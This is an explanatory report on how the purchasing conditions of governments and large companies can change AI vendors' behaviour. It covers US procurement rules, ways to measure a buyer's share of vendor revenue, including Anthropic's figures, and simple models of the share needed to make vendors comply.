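# How the purchasing standards of governments and large companies shape the AI industry

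## How a buyer's conditions can change an industry

A purchasing standard is a condition that a buyer requires or rewards when choosing a product or vendor. Governments have used such standards for decades to get things that price competition alone would not provide, such as office software that blind employees can use and contractors who protect military data. Large companies set similar terms for their suppliers. Governments and large companies now buy artificial intelligence, and some have begun to set conditions on how vendors test their models, what they disclose and how far they open their systems to inspection.

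Unlike a regulator, whose rules bind every vendor, a buyer controls only its own spending. A vendor that dislikes the buyer's terms can sell to somebody else, so it is an open question how much a buyer can change an industry. A buyer can also use its terms to reward or punish a vendor for having safeguards.

### How a large organisation buys

US federal purchasing is a convenient model because its rules are public. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Federal Procurement Process and Resources* (2023) describes the process. An agency first decides what it needs and how to buy it. For a contract above $25,000, it normally posts a solicitation, a public notice of what it wants, how to make an offer, how it will choose, and the deadline. Staff evaluate the offers against the criteria in that notice. The agency then awards the contract, usually to one firm, after determining that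 the firm is "responsible", which roughly means fit to do the work.

From that point, the contract terms govern. Officials pay invoices, monitor performance and sometimes modify the terms. Many contracts run for a fixed period with an option to extend. The buyer can apply its standard again at renewal, though with less leverage if it has built its own systems around the vendor's product by then. Agencies can also order from a shared catalogue, the Federal Supply Schedule. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's shared purchasing, awards contracts to many vendors, and other agencies buy from them at the listed prices. A condition for entering the catalogue therefore affects every agency that orders from it.

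The government's last step is to terminate the contract, which the rules for commercial products allow either for cause, meaning the vendor's failure, or for the government's own convenience. Draft AI terms that GSA circulated in March 2026 would add a stage before termination. According to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA’s New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026), the government could assess an AI system and suspend its use until the vendor fixed the problem. A contractor that lost its contract for breaching the government's "Unbiased AI Principles" could also owe the cost of removing the system.

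Companies follow much the same sequence with fewer formalities. They need not publish their criteria, and a losing vendor has little ground for complaint.

### Floors, discriminators and flow-down

Suppose a health ministry wants an AI system to answer its public telephone line. It could require every vendor's model to pass an independent test for dangerous medical advice. A vendor that did not meet this minimum could not win the contract, however cheap or capable its product.

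The ministry could also make fast incident reporting a discriminator, worth up to 15 of 100 evaluation points. A vendor that promises a report within a day would earn 15 points, and one that promises a report within a week would earn 5. A vendor that promises nothing would earn none but could still win on quality and price.

Now suppose a consultancy wins the contract and builds the service on another company's model. The contract may require the consultancy to include the same reporting duty in its agreement with the model's developer. Such a duty is called a flow-down, and it binds the developer even though the developer never signed a contract with the ministry.

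US rules contain a close counterpart to the first two. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 15.1* (2025) describes a "lowest price technically acceptable" competition, in which officials check offers for acceptability, do not rank them on anything else, and take the cheapest. In a "tradeoff" competition they may pay more for a better offer if they can justify the extra cost. The incentives differ a good deal. Under a pure floor a vendor gains nothing by exceeding the minimum, and every dollar it spends on doing so makes its bid less competitive. The regulation tells civilian agencies to avoid lowest-price competitions, as far as practicable, when they buy mainly information technology or cybersecurity services, which leaves room for discriminators in much AI buying. (An agency can still put a floor inside a tradeoff competition.)

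That text is being rewritten. While formal rulemaking continues, nearly all agencies are buying under class deviations, which are authorised departures from the regulation, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, a September 2026 analysis by the law firm Wiley. The rewritten version keeps both kinds of competition, as the side-by-side contents list in Wifcon's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul of Part 15* shows.

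Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argues that a discriminator, though it sounds milder, is often the stronger tool at first, because vendors change their behaviour to gain the advantage before anyone has announced a mandate. The paper also argues that such preferences tend to become floors. Flow-down can likewise happen without an explicit order. A main contractor that certifies compliance is liable under the False Claims Act, the US law against defrauding the government, if a supplier's failure makes the certificate false, so it has a strong reason to pass the obligation on to its suppliers.

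### Selection and adaptation

A purchasing standard can change an industry through selection or adaptation. In selection, vendors that meet the standard grow while others shrink or leave the market. In adaptation, existing vendors change their products or conduct to meet it.

Vendor A has half the market and a safety score of 40 out of 100. Vendor B has 30 per cent and scores 60; vendor C has 20 per cent and scores 80. Weighting each score by market share gives an average of 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 80 = 54. One buyer, responsible for 10 per cent of all spending, buys from A.

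| What happens | A: share, score | B: share, score | C: share, score | Market average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50%, 40 | 30%, 60 | 20%, 80 | 54 |
| The buyer moves from A to C | 40%, 40 | 30%, 60 | 30%, 80 | 58 |
| A improves and keeps the buyer | 50%, 48 | 30%, 60 | 20%, 80 | 58 |
| A improves but loses the buyer anyway | 40%, 48 | 30%, 60 | 30%, 80 | 61.2 |
| C leaves; its customers split in proportion | 62.5%, 40 | 37.5%, 60 | none | 47.5 |

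When the buyer moves to C, the average rises by four points even though no vendor has made anything safer. It rises by the same amount when A improves and no customer moves, so someone who looked only at the average could not tell the two cases apart. As the last row shows, a buyer's conditions can also make the market worse if they drive out the vendor with the best score.

The general sum has two parts. Write *sᵢ* for vendor *i*'s market share, *zᵢ* for its score and *Z* for the market average. A bar marks the mean of the values before and after, and Δ the change between them. Then

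ΔZ = Σ s̄ᵢ Δzᵢ + Σ z̄ᵢ Δsᵢ

The change in the average is the sum of each vendor's own improvement, weighted by its typical share, and each vendor's change in share, weighted by its typical score. In the fourth row, A's improvement contributes 0.45 × 8 = 3.6, and the shift of ten percentage points of share from A to C contributes 0.10 × (80 − 44) = 3.6, for a total of 7.2. The formula covers only vendors present at both dates, so vendors that enter or leave between them need separate terms.

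Economists use this sum to study productivity, and it is related to the Price equation of evolutionary biology. That equation, stated in general form in *The generalized Price equation* (2020), separates changes in how common each type is from changes in the types themselves.

The productivity studies suggest that improvement inside firms usually contributes more than shifts in share between them. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, applied the formula to about 36,000 manufacturing firms in four countries between 2000 and 2007. In the median industry, shifts in share between continuing firms accounted for 10 per cent of productivity growth in France, 9 per cent in the US, 6 per cent in the UK and −1 per cent in Germany. Improvement inside firms accounted for nearly all the rest.

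Other studies give selection a larger role. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, compared earlier work and found that improvement within plants accounted for 23 to 100 per cent of growth in one measure of productivity and 79 to 120 per cent in another. (A figure above 100 means that the other components together lowered the average.) The results depend heavily on the length of the period studied. In US manufacturing, plants that closed within a year held 2 per cent of employment at the start of that year, while plants that closed within ten years held 28 per cent at the start of the decade. Dosi and colleagues could not identify true entry and exit in their data, so their figures omit that part of selection.

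These percentages don't carry over to AI, because market shares may move much faster there than in steel or textiles, and because competition over productivity puts a different pressure on firms than a buyer's standard does. Still, someone designing a standard to get results within a contract or two should probably rely first on vendors adapting. Switching vendors also has a limited effect, since a buyer with 10 per cent of the market can raise the average by at most 0.10 × (80 − 40) = 4 points by moving its own money from A to C. Adaptation isn't limited in this way, because a vendor that improves its product may improve it for every customer.

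The distinction between selection and adaptation also depends on whether one compares firms or versions of their models. A firm sells several models, and often several versions of one model at the same time. Suppose A's score of 40 comes from an old version that scores 30 and a new one that scores 50, with half its sales in each. If sales of the new version rise to 90 per cent, A's score becomes 48. This looks like adaptation at the level of firms, but it is pure selection at the level of versions because neither version has changed. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) uses the Price equation in this nested way for teams, departments and firms, and the method extends easily to models and versions.

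Buyers' choices can also favor a vendor without favoring its more careful product. A vendor may grow by winning government work with a careful new version while its private customers keep choosing the cheaper old one. A purchasing standard therefore needs to specify whether each condition applies to the vendor or to a particular version of its product. Requiring an incident-reporting process is a condition on the vendor, while requiring a passed test is a condition on one version and lapses when the vendor replaces that version.

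### Safety requirements and cooperation requirements

Conditions on AI fall into two groups, safety and cooperation. Safety requirements cover testing, security, incident reporting and reliability. Cooperation requirements cover whether the vendor gives the buyer and outside evaluators access, submits to audits and lets the buyer take its data elsewhere. In principle, they could also cover how AI agents, which are systems that take actions on their own, treat people and other agents.

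The March 2026 GSA draft has examples of both. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* lists reporting and documentation duties, along with unannounced government assessments of contractors' AI systems for bias and ideological neutrality. A brief search of US material found no purchasing standard that governs how an agent must treat other agents or people outside the contract. The closest term, in GSA's *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, covers how a system responds to its buyer and bars it from refusing to produce outputs or analyses on the basis of the vendor's own discretionary policies. *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (Robles 2026) reports that GSA later revised the draft and that contractors had until 3 August 2026 to comment on the new version, so the March wording may not last.

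The refusal term also shows that the two groups can conflict. Some of a vendor's discretionary policies are safeguards against misuse, so a vendor that removed them to comply would become more cooperative towards this buyer but might well become less safe.

### The chain from condition to industry

A purchasing standard changes an industry as its author intends only if four conditions hold: the buyer asks for the right thing, the buyer can check it, the buyer matters enough to the vendor, and the resulting change reaches other customers. If each condition had an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, all four would hold only 41 per cent of the time. In practice the conditions are not independent (a very large buyer matters more to the vendor and can also afford better testers), but a standard that meets three of them well still fails if it does not meet the fourth.

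Real buyers don't have the safety score that the invented market included, so they must settle for something they can write into a contract, such as a completed test, a certificate or a published policy. Vendors will adapt to whatever the contract requires. A buyer who requires a published policy will get one, but not necessarily a safer product.

US agencies have a poor record of checking whether AI vendors meet their conditions, and a condition that nobody can check favours the vendors most willing to overstate their compliance. In *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse*, Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird (2024) found that agencies had limited capacity to evaluate AI systems and their vendors, and monitored contracts too little after signing them. Two years later, Tillipman judged that agency buyers still generally could not assess a leading model's cyber capabilities from scratch,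 which is why they rely on central testing bodies.

*Mattering to the vendor.* Buyer share can mean a buyer's share of the whole market's revenue or of one vendor's revenue. In the invented market, the buyer accounts for 10 per cent of the market's revenue but 20 per cent of A's, and A's managers will look at the second figure when they decide whether to comply. Complying pays for every vendor only if the buyer's share is above some minimum, called the threshold share. Tillipman observes that government contractors lobby, protest and sue over terms but rarely walk away. That is good evidence about firms that deal with the US government, which is at once customer, rule writer and gatekeeper. It may not apply to firms that sell to a bank or a hospital chain, whose only leverage is its budget.

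Spillover is the effect of a buyer's standard on products sold to customers who never asked for it, and most of the gain from adaptation depends on it. When A raised its score from 40 to 48 for all its customers, the market average rose by 4 points. If A had sold the compliant version only to the large buyer, which makes up 10% of the market, and the old version to everyone else, the average would have risen by 0.10 × 8 = 0.8 points.

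Tillipman's example of successful spillover is Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which required US agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. Maintaining one accessible product for all customers cost vendors less than keeping a separate version for the government, and other buyers began to ask for the same documentation. AI vendors may face different costs, because a developer can often change how a model behaves for one customer by editing its standing instructions or a filter, without building a second product.

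## Measuring how much of the AI market a buyer controls

How seriously a vendor takes a buyer's conditions depends largely on how much money it would lose by ignoring them. Four percentages can express that loss, and people often quote one when they need another. With the US government as the buyer and one leading AI developer as the vendor, they range from under 1% to more than 10%.

### Four measures of buyer share

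A buyer's share of *market revenue* is its spending on a product divided by all customers' spending on it. This share limits what the buyer can achieve by moving its own money between vendors, so the buyer can use it to decide whether to act alone or recruit others.

The buyer's share of *one vendor's revenue*, which bears on that vendor's decision to comply, depends on how the buyer divides its orders. If the buyer has a share *b* of the market and places a fraction *f* of its orders with a vendor whose market share is *s*, then

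buyer's share of the vendor's revenue = b × f / s

In the invented market, the buyer with 10 per cent of all spending provided 20 per cent of A's revenue. If it moves everything to C, which then has 30 per cent of the market, it provides 33 per cent of C's revenue (0.10 × 1 / 0.30). With the same budget, a buyer has more influence over a small vendor than over a large one, and less over each vendor if it spreads its orders to keep them competing.

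The buyer's share of a vendor's *expected growth* matters when compliance requires investment before any sales, such as building a secured version of the product or hiring a permanent testing team. Suppose a vendor sells $100 million a year, including $5 million to a ministry, and expects to sell $120 million next year, including $15 million to the ministry. The ministry provides 5 per cent of current revenue but half of the expected growth. Share of expected growth is also the measure to use for a vendor that does not yet sell to the buyer, since the buyer's share of its current revenue is zero.

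Finally, a buyer can *reach revenue indirectly*, through contractors and resellers that pass its conditions on. Measuring this revenue helps the buyer decide how broad to make these flow-down conditions. A consultancy might buy $100 million of AI a year and use $20 million of it on government work. A flow-down limited to government work covers the $20 million, while one that applies to the consultancy's whole business covers the full $100 million but will meet more resistance.

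### US federal spending on AI

In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, a study for the Brookings Institution, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) counted federal contracts whose descriptions contained "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The last column here shows the committed money divided by the length of each period.

| Contracts starting | Number | Money committed | Potential value | Committed per year |
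|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2016 – Jan 2022 | 472 | $261m | $355m | about $50m |
| Jan 2022 – Sept 2023 | 489 | $675m | $4.6bn | about $0.4bn |
| Sept 2023 – Mar 2026 | 1,743 | $7.2bn | $91.8bn | about $2.9bn |

Committed money ("obligated", in budget language) is what the government has legally bound itself to pay. Potential value is the most it could pay if agencies used every option and placed every order the contracts allow. In the latest period, agencies had committed about 8 cents for each dollar of potential value, compared with 74 cents in the first. Most of the potential value is in contracts that price each order separately, and agencies may never place many of those orders. The $91.8 billion therefore roughly indicates expected growth and does not belong in a calculation of current share.

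The unequal periods also exaggerate the trend. Committed money rose almost elevenfold between the last two rows, but only about sevenfold per year.

The Defense Department holds 1,319 of the 1,743 contracts, or 76 per cent, and 98.9 per cent of the total potential value. The Department of Health and Human Services has the second-highest number of contracts, but their potential value is $138 million, compared with $90.7 billion for the Defense Department's. A standard that bound only civilian agencies would therefore apply to about a quarter of the contracts and roughly 1 per cent of the potential value.

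A keyword search can miss an office-software contract that includes an AI assistant, and it can count the whole value of a consulting contract that mentions AI once. Consulting and technical work seems to make up much of the total. Dawson, Denford and Desouza name Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC as the firms that dominate contract value in *Federal AI Spending in 2026*. None of the five is a leading developer of general-purpose models, so federal AI money probably reaches those developers mostly through other companies.

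### Choosing a denominator

Denford and colleagues compare federal growth with a projection that worldwide AI spending will rise from $1.75 trillion in 2025 to $2.52 trillion in 2026. The federal $2.9 billion a year is about 0.1 per cent of the 2026 figure, but that percentage is close to meaningless. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models and one of the industry's leaders, earned revenue at a rate of about $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. That is under 3 per cent of the worldwide total, so most of the total must be spending on something other than access to models.

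Worldwide totals for AI spending can include chips, data centres and consulting, even though a buyer's condition on model testing does not bind a company that builds data centres. The totals can also count the same dollar several times, as when a bank pays Anthropic for Claude, Anthropic rents computers from Amazon, and Amazon buys the chips.

A buyer's share can be measured by dividing its spending on the product that a condition covers by the revenue that the vendors who must comply earn from that product. For a testing requirement, the product is access to models, so the government's spending should include its purchases of model access and exclude consultants' fees. The contract data don't separate the two, but they allow a rough upper limit. If all of the $2.9 billion committed per year had gone to Anthropic, it would have been about 4 per cent of the company's annualised third-quarter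 revenue. The true federal share of the market for models is probably well below that, unless the keyword search missed a lot of spending.

### Anthropic's revenue and the government's share

In March 2026 Anthropic sued to keep the Pentagon from putting it on a national-security blacklist, and its executives described its government business in court declarations. According to a Reuters summary in The Standard, the company's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, expected more than half a billion dollars of annual recurring revenue from public-sector customers in 2026. (Annual recurring revenue is the yearly value of the contracts and subscriptions running at a given moment.)

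The research firm Sacra, in its company profile *Anthropic*, gives the quarterly revenue needed to turn that into a share.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Annualised | $0.5bn as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.73bn | $18.9bn | 2.6% |
| Second | $11.56bn | $46.2bn | 1.1% |
| Third | $16.96bn | $67.8bn | 0.7% |

The first row agrees with the estimate by Galileo Research (2026) that Anthropic's revenue was running at $19–20 billion a year in March. Half a billion dollars thus fell from 2.6 to 0.7 per cent of the company's revenue in two quarters, without any agency having to cut its budget. The general rule is

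new share = old share × (growth in the buyer's spending / growth in the vendor's revenue)

where both kinds of growth are multiples. Anthropic's revenue grew 3.6-fold, so public-sector revenue would have had to reach about $1.8 billion a year to stay at 2.6 per cent. Even if it had doubled to $1 billion, its share would have fallen to 1.5 per cent.

The 2.6 per cent is a generous estimate. The half-billion was a forecast for the year, made while Anthropic was trying to show a court how much it stood to lose. Ramasamy warned that this revenue could disappear if defence contractors cut ties, so the figure also seems to include sales through them. Anthropic later put government agency contracts at less than 1 per cent of annual revenue in its share prospectus, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Government Tensions Could Hurt Its Business* (2026).

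Other vendors depend on the government far more. SpaceX, a rocket company that also has an AI business, told investors that good relations with US agencies were critical to it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). The same federal standard can therefore influence one vendor much more than its competitor.

In March, Ramasamy projected that public-sector business would reach multiple billions within five years. If that meant $3 billion, the increase would have equalled 13 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at the time, enough to justify some investment in compliance. Over the next two quarters, however, the company's annualised revenue rose by $49 billion, almost twenty times that increase. Vendors base their decisions on the forecasts they have, so a buyer may have the most influence just before private demand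 surges.

Private customers lose influence in the same way. In 2025 two unnamed customers each provided 12 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, according to a Chinese-language report on a leaked version of the company's prospectus (程, 2026, *Anthropic招股书，全招了*). Each spent about $550 million. By the third quarter of 2026, a customer spending the same amount a year would have provided 0.8 per cent of revenue.

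Anthropic filed the public version of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Sacra, drawing on the filing, reports that no customer exceeded 10 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and that the five largest together provided about 25 per cent, or roughly 5 per cent each on average. In the third quarter, the top five provided 21 per cent. If the threshold share is above 10 per cent, no single Anthropic customer reached it over the nine months.

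Most corporate buyers control very little of the AI market. About 250 customers pay Anthropic $10 million or more a year, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). A customer paying exactly $10 million provides 0.015 per cent of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue, so it would take 68 such customers to make up 1 per cent. Large companies may matter more as future customers. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, but in the third quarter this spending was less than 0.1 per cent of their total expenses.

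A search found no comparable figures for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. A buyer can work out its own spending from invoices, but it also needs the vendor's total, which it could ask bidders to disclose in confidence. GSA has half of what it needs, because its September 2026 agreement with OpenAI requires the company to report government usage and savings, according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026).

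### Contractors and cloud marketplaces

Fried reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. At least one of the three must have carried 10 per cent or more of the revenue, so the customer figures must count the buyers who use the marketplaces. At least one of these companies therefore handles more of Anthropic's revenue than any customer provides, and could impose a condition on all the sales it handles by changing its terms for listed models.

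An agency that buys Claude through a cloud marketplace sets conditions only for its own order. It may also find it hard to tell what share of the vendor's revenue it provides, because its payment goes to the cloud company first. Vendors may record these sales differently, with one counting the customer's full payment as revenue and another counting only what remains after the reseller's cut. An analyst should check which method each vendor uses before comparing a buyer's share of two vendors' revenue.

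The March court declarations give a rare estimate of how far the Defense Department's influence extends through its contractors. Ramasamy expected Anthropic to lose more than $150 million of annual recurring revenue tied to existing and expected Defense Department contracts, about 0.8 per cent of the company's annualised revenue at the time. The chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said the whole business could lose multiple billions of dollars in 2026. Even $2 billion would have been more than a tenth of that annualised revenue.

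The difference between the two estimates depends on how other companies would react. Anthropic argued that the Pentagon's designation covered Claude only where a contractor used it directly in Pentagon work. Rao nonetheless warned that Anthropic could lose between 50 and 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other firms dependent on the department. A contractor may well drop a vendor entirely rather than keep one system for the Pentagon and another for everyone else, so a flow-down can affect more business than its wording covers. Rao's figure was a litigant's estimate of harm, though, and Anthropic's revenue more than tripled over the next two quarters despite any losses.

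### Why revenue can understate influence

AI companies' revenue from federal agencies has become a poor measure of how much those agencies use AI, because OneGov, GSA's programme of government-wide deals with technology companies, gives them large discounts. In August 2025 Anthropic began offering Claude to federal agencies for a nominal $1, and in September 2026 it extended the offer by a month (Robles, 2026, *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month*). From the end of October, a 40 per cent discount on metered use replaced the $1 offer (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic gives US governments 40% off Claude in a new GSA deal*). The discount runs until 31 January 2029 and also covers state and local governments. OpenAI agreed to a 50 per cent discount for 27 months from October.

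While the $1 offer lasted, agencies that relied on it provided almost no revenue however much they used the product. Use of Claude across federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026). Under the new terms, $100 of use at list price appears as $60 of revenue for Anthropic or $50 for OpenAI. To compare a government buyer with a customer paying list price, divide its spending by 0.6 or 0.5. (Large companies negotiate discounts as well, so the correction is smaller against them.)

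Anthropic estimates that the new agreement will save the government $1 billion. If that saving comes entirely from the 40 per cent discount over 27 months, the government would receive $2.5 billion of use at list price and pay $1.5 billion for it, or about $670 million a year. Those payments would equal 1 per cent of annualised third-quarter revenue, or 1.6 per cent if the use is valued at list price. The company has not explained its estimate, but the annual payment figure is close to Ramasamy's half-billion.

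A customer that provides a small share of a vendor's revenue can account for a much larger share of its profit. Anthropic has promised to pay for much of its computing capacity whether or not customers use it. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, about 15 per cent of revenue. A customer spending half a billion dollars a year would pay $125 million a quarter, or 1.1 per cent of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue. About $106 million of that would remain after serving costs, which equals 11 per cent of the $974 million second-quarter operating profit reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). A vendor with high fixed costs and thin profits therefore has more reason to keep a small customer than the customer's share of revenue suggests.

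The OneGov deals give the government less of this leverage than they could. Agencies have no minimum spend, so they can threaten to leave at any time, but the vendor can't count on their money when it decides whether to invest in compliance. A buyer that wants an expensive change could guarantee a minimum spend in return.

Vendors that sold their product for $1 evidently wanted something other than immediate revenue. A federal customer may reassure a bank or hospital considering the same product, and employees who learn one system may want to keep it. Classified work offers experience that a vendor can't get from private customers. Ordinary introductory pricing could also explain much of the discount, and the move to metered charges after 14 months fits that explanation. The discounts alone therefore can't show how much vendors value the prestige of having a federal customer.

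The US government also has powers over AI companies that don't depend on how much it buys. *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, and that the company disabled them for every customer to be sure of complying. The restrictions, which the department later lifted, temporarily stopped all sales of both models, although the government provided less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue.

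Official disapproval can also frighten private customers, some of whom cut or paused deals after the Pentagon's designation. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the dispute could significantly harm its reputation however the courts rule. A vendor may accept a federal condition to protect its standing with a regulator as much as to protect a contract.

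## Calculating the share needed to change vendors' behaviour

Whether 1 per cent of a vendor's revenue is enough to change its behaviour depends on what the buyer asks for. The vendor has to weigh the cost of complying against the profit it would lose by refusing. The threshold share is the share of revenue at which the two are equal, and it can be calculated with a simple model. The model here uses round numbers for illustration and is not a published estimate.

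### A market of identical vendors

Suppose all vendors are alike, with an average annual revenue of 1 and a profit margin of *m* on each sale. Buyers who account for a share *s* of the market's revenue purchase only from compliant vendors. All other customers are indifferent to compliance. Complying costs a vendor *c* a year, as a fraction of average revenue.

If a fraction *x* of vendors complies, those vendors divide the demanding buyers' money among themselves, and each receives *s/x*. With a 1 per cent buyer and a tenth of vendors complying, for example, each compliant vendor gains 10 per cent of average revenue. It keeps the fraction *m* of that as profit, so

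gain from complying = s·m/x − c

Vendors join as long as the gain is positive and drop out when it is negative. The market settles where the gain is zero, or where every vendor has joined:

x = min(1, s·m/c)

Every vendor complies once *s* reaches the threshold market share, *c/m*. The following results assume a margin of 40 per cent.

| Yearly cost of complying | Threshold share | Vendors that a 1% buyer moves | Vendors that a 5% buyer moves |
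|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% of revenue | 0.5% | all | all |
| 2% of revenue | 5% | 20% | all |
| 5% of revenue | 12.5% | 8% | 40% |

For a vendor with $10 billion of revenue, these costs are $20 million, $200 million and $500 million a year. The lowest might pay for outside tests and paperwork, while the highest would let the company substantially change how it builds its products.

The margin *m* is the profit on additional sales, which can be far higher than a company's overall profit margin because an AI developer pays its researchers and trains its models whether or not it keeps a particular buyer. Anthropic's serving costs are about 15 per cent of revenue, which would put *m* near 85 per cent and lower the three thresholds to 0.2, 2.4 and 5.9 per cent. For a reseller that keeps 10 per cent of each sale, the thresholds would be 2, 20 and 50 per cent.

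Fractions of vendors can also mislead when a market has only a few vendors. In a market of five equal vendors, 8 per cent of vendors is less than half a vendor. If only one vendor complied, it would receive all of the 1 per cent buyer's spending, equal to 5 per cent of an average vendor's revenue, and earn a profit equal to 2 per cent of that revenue. If complying costs 5 per cent of revenue, no vendor will comply and the buyer will get no acceptable offers. The buyer would need 2.5 per cent of the market to attract one vendor and 5 per cent to have two competing for the contract. Lundberg and Marklund, in *Public procurement as an environmental policy instrument of control*, warn that green purchasing policies may likewise have little effect when adapting is expensive, because too few suppliers may adapt and take part.

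### When private customers dislike the compliant product

A compliant AI model may be slower or refuse more requests, and some private customers may stop buying it. Suppose a vendor that complies loses a fraction *d* of its private sales. When every other vendor already complies, its gain is m[s − d(1 − s)] − c, and the threshold share becomes

(c/m + d) / (1 + d)

For the cheapest requirement in the table, *c/m* is 0.5 per cent. The threshold rises from 0.5 per cent to about 9.5 per cent if complying loses a vendor 10 per cent of its private sales, and to about 23 per cent if it loses 30 per cent. A buyer with a 1 per cent share could get every vendor to comply if private customers were indifferent, but gets only about a tenth of them to comply when *d* is 10 per cent.

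Conversely, a rise in private sales lowers the threshold. With a compliance cost of 2 per cent, a 2 per cent rise lowers it from 5 to 3.1 per cent. A 5 per cent rise lowers it to zero, and vendors would then comply without pressure from the large buyer.

Private customers' reactions also determine whether a buyer loses influence as its vendor grows. At a 40 per cent margin, $500 million of annual public-sector revenue earns a vendor $200 million of profit, whether its total revenue is $19 billion, as Anthropic's annualised revenue was in the first quarter of 2026, or $68 billion, as it was in the third. If complying costs a fixed $100 million, the vendor should comply in both cases. But if complying drives away 1 per cent of private sales, the vendor would lose about $74 million of profit in the first case and $270 million in the second, so it would comply at the smaller size and refuse at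 the larger. A buyer's falling share of revenue therefore matters most for requirements that affect the vendor's other customers.

### Selling the buyer a separate version

The vendor can avoid that loss with a split product line, in which it makes a compliant version for one buyer and leaves the version for everyone else unchanged. If the extra version costs *g* a year, the vendor prefers to split when

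g < m(1 − s)d

The right-hand side is the profit the vendor would lose by changing the product for all its customers. If its margin is 40 per cent, the buyer accounts for 1 per cent of its revenue, and the change would lose it 10 per cent of private sales, the lost profit is 3.96 per cent of revenue. A vendor with $10 billion of revenue would therefore spend up to $396 million a year on a separate version rather than sell the compliant one to everybody. If private customers are indifferent to the change, *d*, the share of private sales lost, is zero and a second version only adds cost.

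Selling a separate version to the buyer lowers the market share the buyer needs. Suppose that version costs 0.5 per cent of revenue on top of the 0.2 per cent for compliance. The threshold is then (c + g)/m, or 1.75 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent if vendors had to change the product for everyone. A buyer with 2 per cent of the market would receive offers from every vendor, but the product sold to other customers would stay the same.

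If the same buyer refused to deal with vendors that sell a separate version to other customers, about 19 per cent of vendors would comply, and they would sell the compliant product to all their customers. The standard would reach nearly ten times as much of the market, but the buyer would have only a fifth as many vendors to choose from. A ministry should probably allow separate versions if it cares only about its own staff, but it has to make them expensive or prohibit them if it wants to change the industry.

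Government versions of AI models already exist. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov in January 2025 for US agencies, which can run it in their own Microsoft Azure cloud. In June 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, and said the models refuse less often when handling classified material. ChatGPT Gov differs from the standard product mainly in where it runs, while Claude Gov also differs in how the models behave.

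The cost of making a separate version for one buyer depends on how late in production it diverges from the standard one. Additional training for one customer costs more than editing a filter or standing instructions, and training a second large model from scratch could cost a great deal. A buyer that wants its conditions to affect what other customers get should therefore attach them to things all versions share, such as the vendor's internal security, its incident reporting or the tests it runs on the underlying model. Conditions on what the finished product refuses to do are among the easiest to meet with a separate version. If a large buyer demands weaker safeguards, a separate version can protect the public by keeping those safeguards out of the product other customers use.

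### Crowding out and economies of scale

Prices are fixed in the model so far, but a large order can change them. Marron (1997) found in *Buying Green* that the effect of a government favouring environmentally better products depends on how production costs change with volume.

If each additional unit costs more to make than the last, the government's orders push up the price and some private customers return to the ordinary product, an effect called crowding out. Suppose that every $1 rise in price leads suppliers to make three more units of the compliant product and private customers to buy one unit fewer. A government order for 100 units then raises the price by $25, so suppliers make 75 more units and private customers buy 25 fewer. If private customers were three times as responsive as suppliers, the same order would produce only 25 extra units and displace 75 private purchases.

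If economies of scale are large, private customers may instead reinforce the policy. A vendor that spends $10 million a year testing a compliant model must recover $1,000 a year from each of its 10,000 customers. If the government adds 10,000 users, the figure falls to $500. The vendor can then cut its price, which makes the compliant model more attractive to everyone else.

AI compliance is probably closer to the second example, because a vendor can write a safety filter once and use it for millions of customers. But some requirements need scarce inputs, such as secure data centres or evaluators with security clearances. A government that reserved much of that capacity could raise the price for a hospital that wanted the same protection, at least until supply caught up.

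Marron also found that a green purchasing policy can increase total environmental harm, because it changes how much the market produces as well as what it produces. Suppose customers use 100 ordinary products, each causing 10 units of harm, for a total of 1,000. After the policy, they use 60 compliant products that cause 8 units each and 60 ordinary ones that cause 10. The average product is less harmful, but total harm has risen to 1,080. A safer AI model could likewise be involved in more incidents overall if it attracts enough new use.

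Private demand can respond to more than price. In *LEED Adopters*, an early draft of a study of green building, Simcoe and Toffel argue that a government's choice of a label can make it better known and more credible, and can help suppliers settle on one standard. They expect the effect to be strongest when the label is still rare and private customers already have something to gain from it. They also note that a sharp cut-off may lead private demand to cluster just above the minimum. That seems most likely where the industry wrote the standard to head off stricter regulation. Simcoe and Toffel found no example of government purchasing causing crowding out, although they knew of some evidence of it from subsidies for green electricity.

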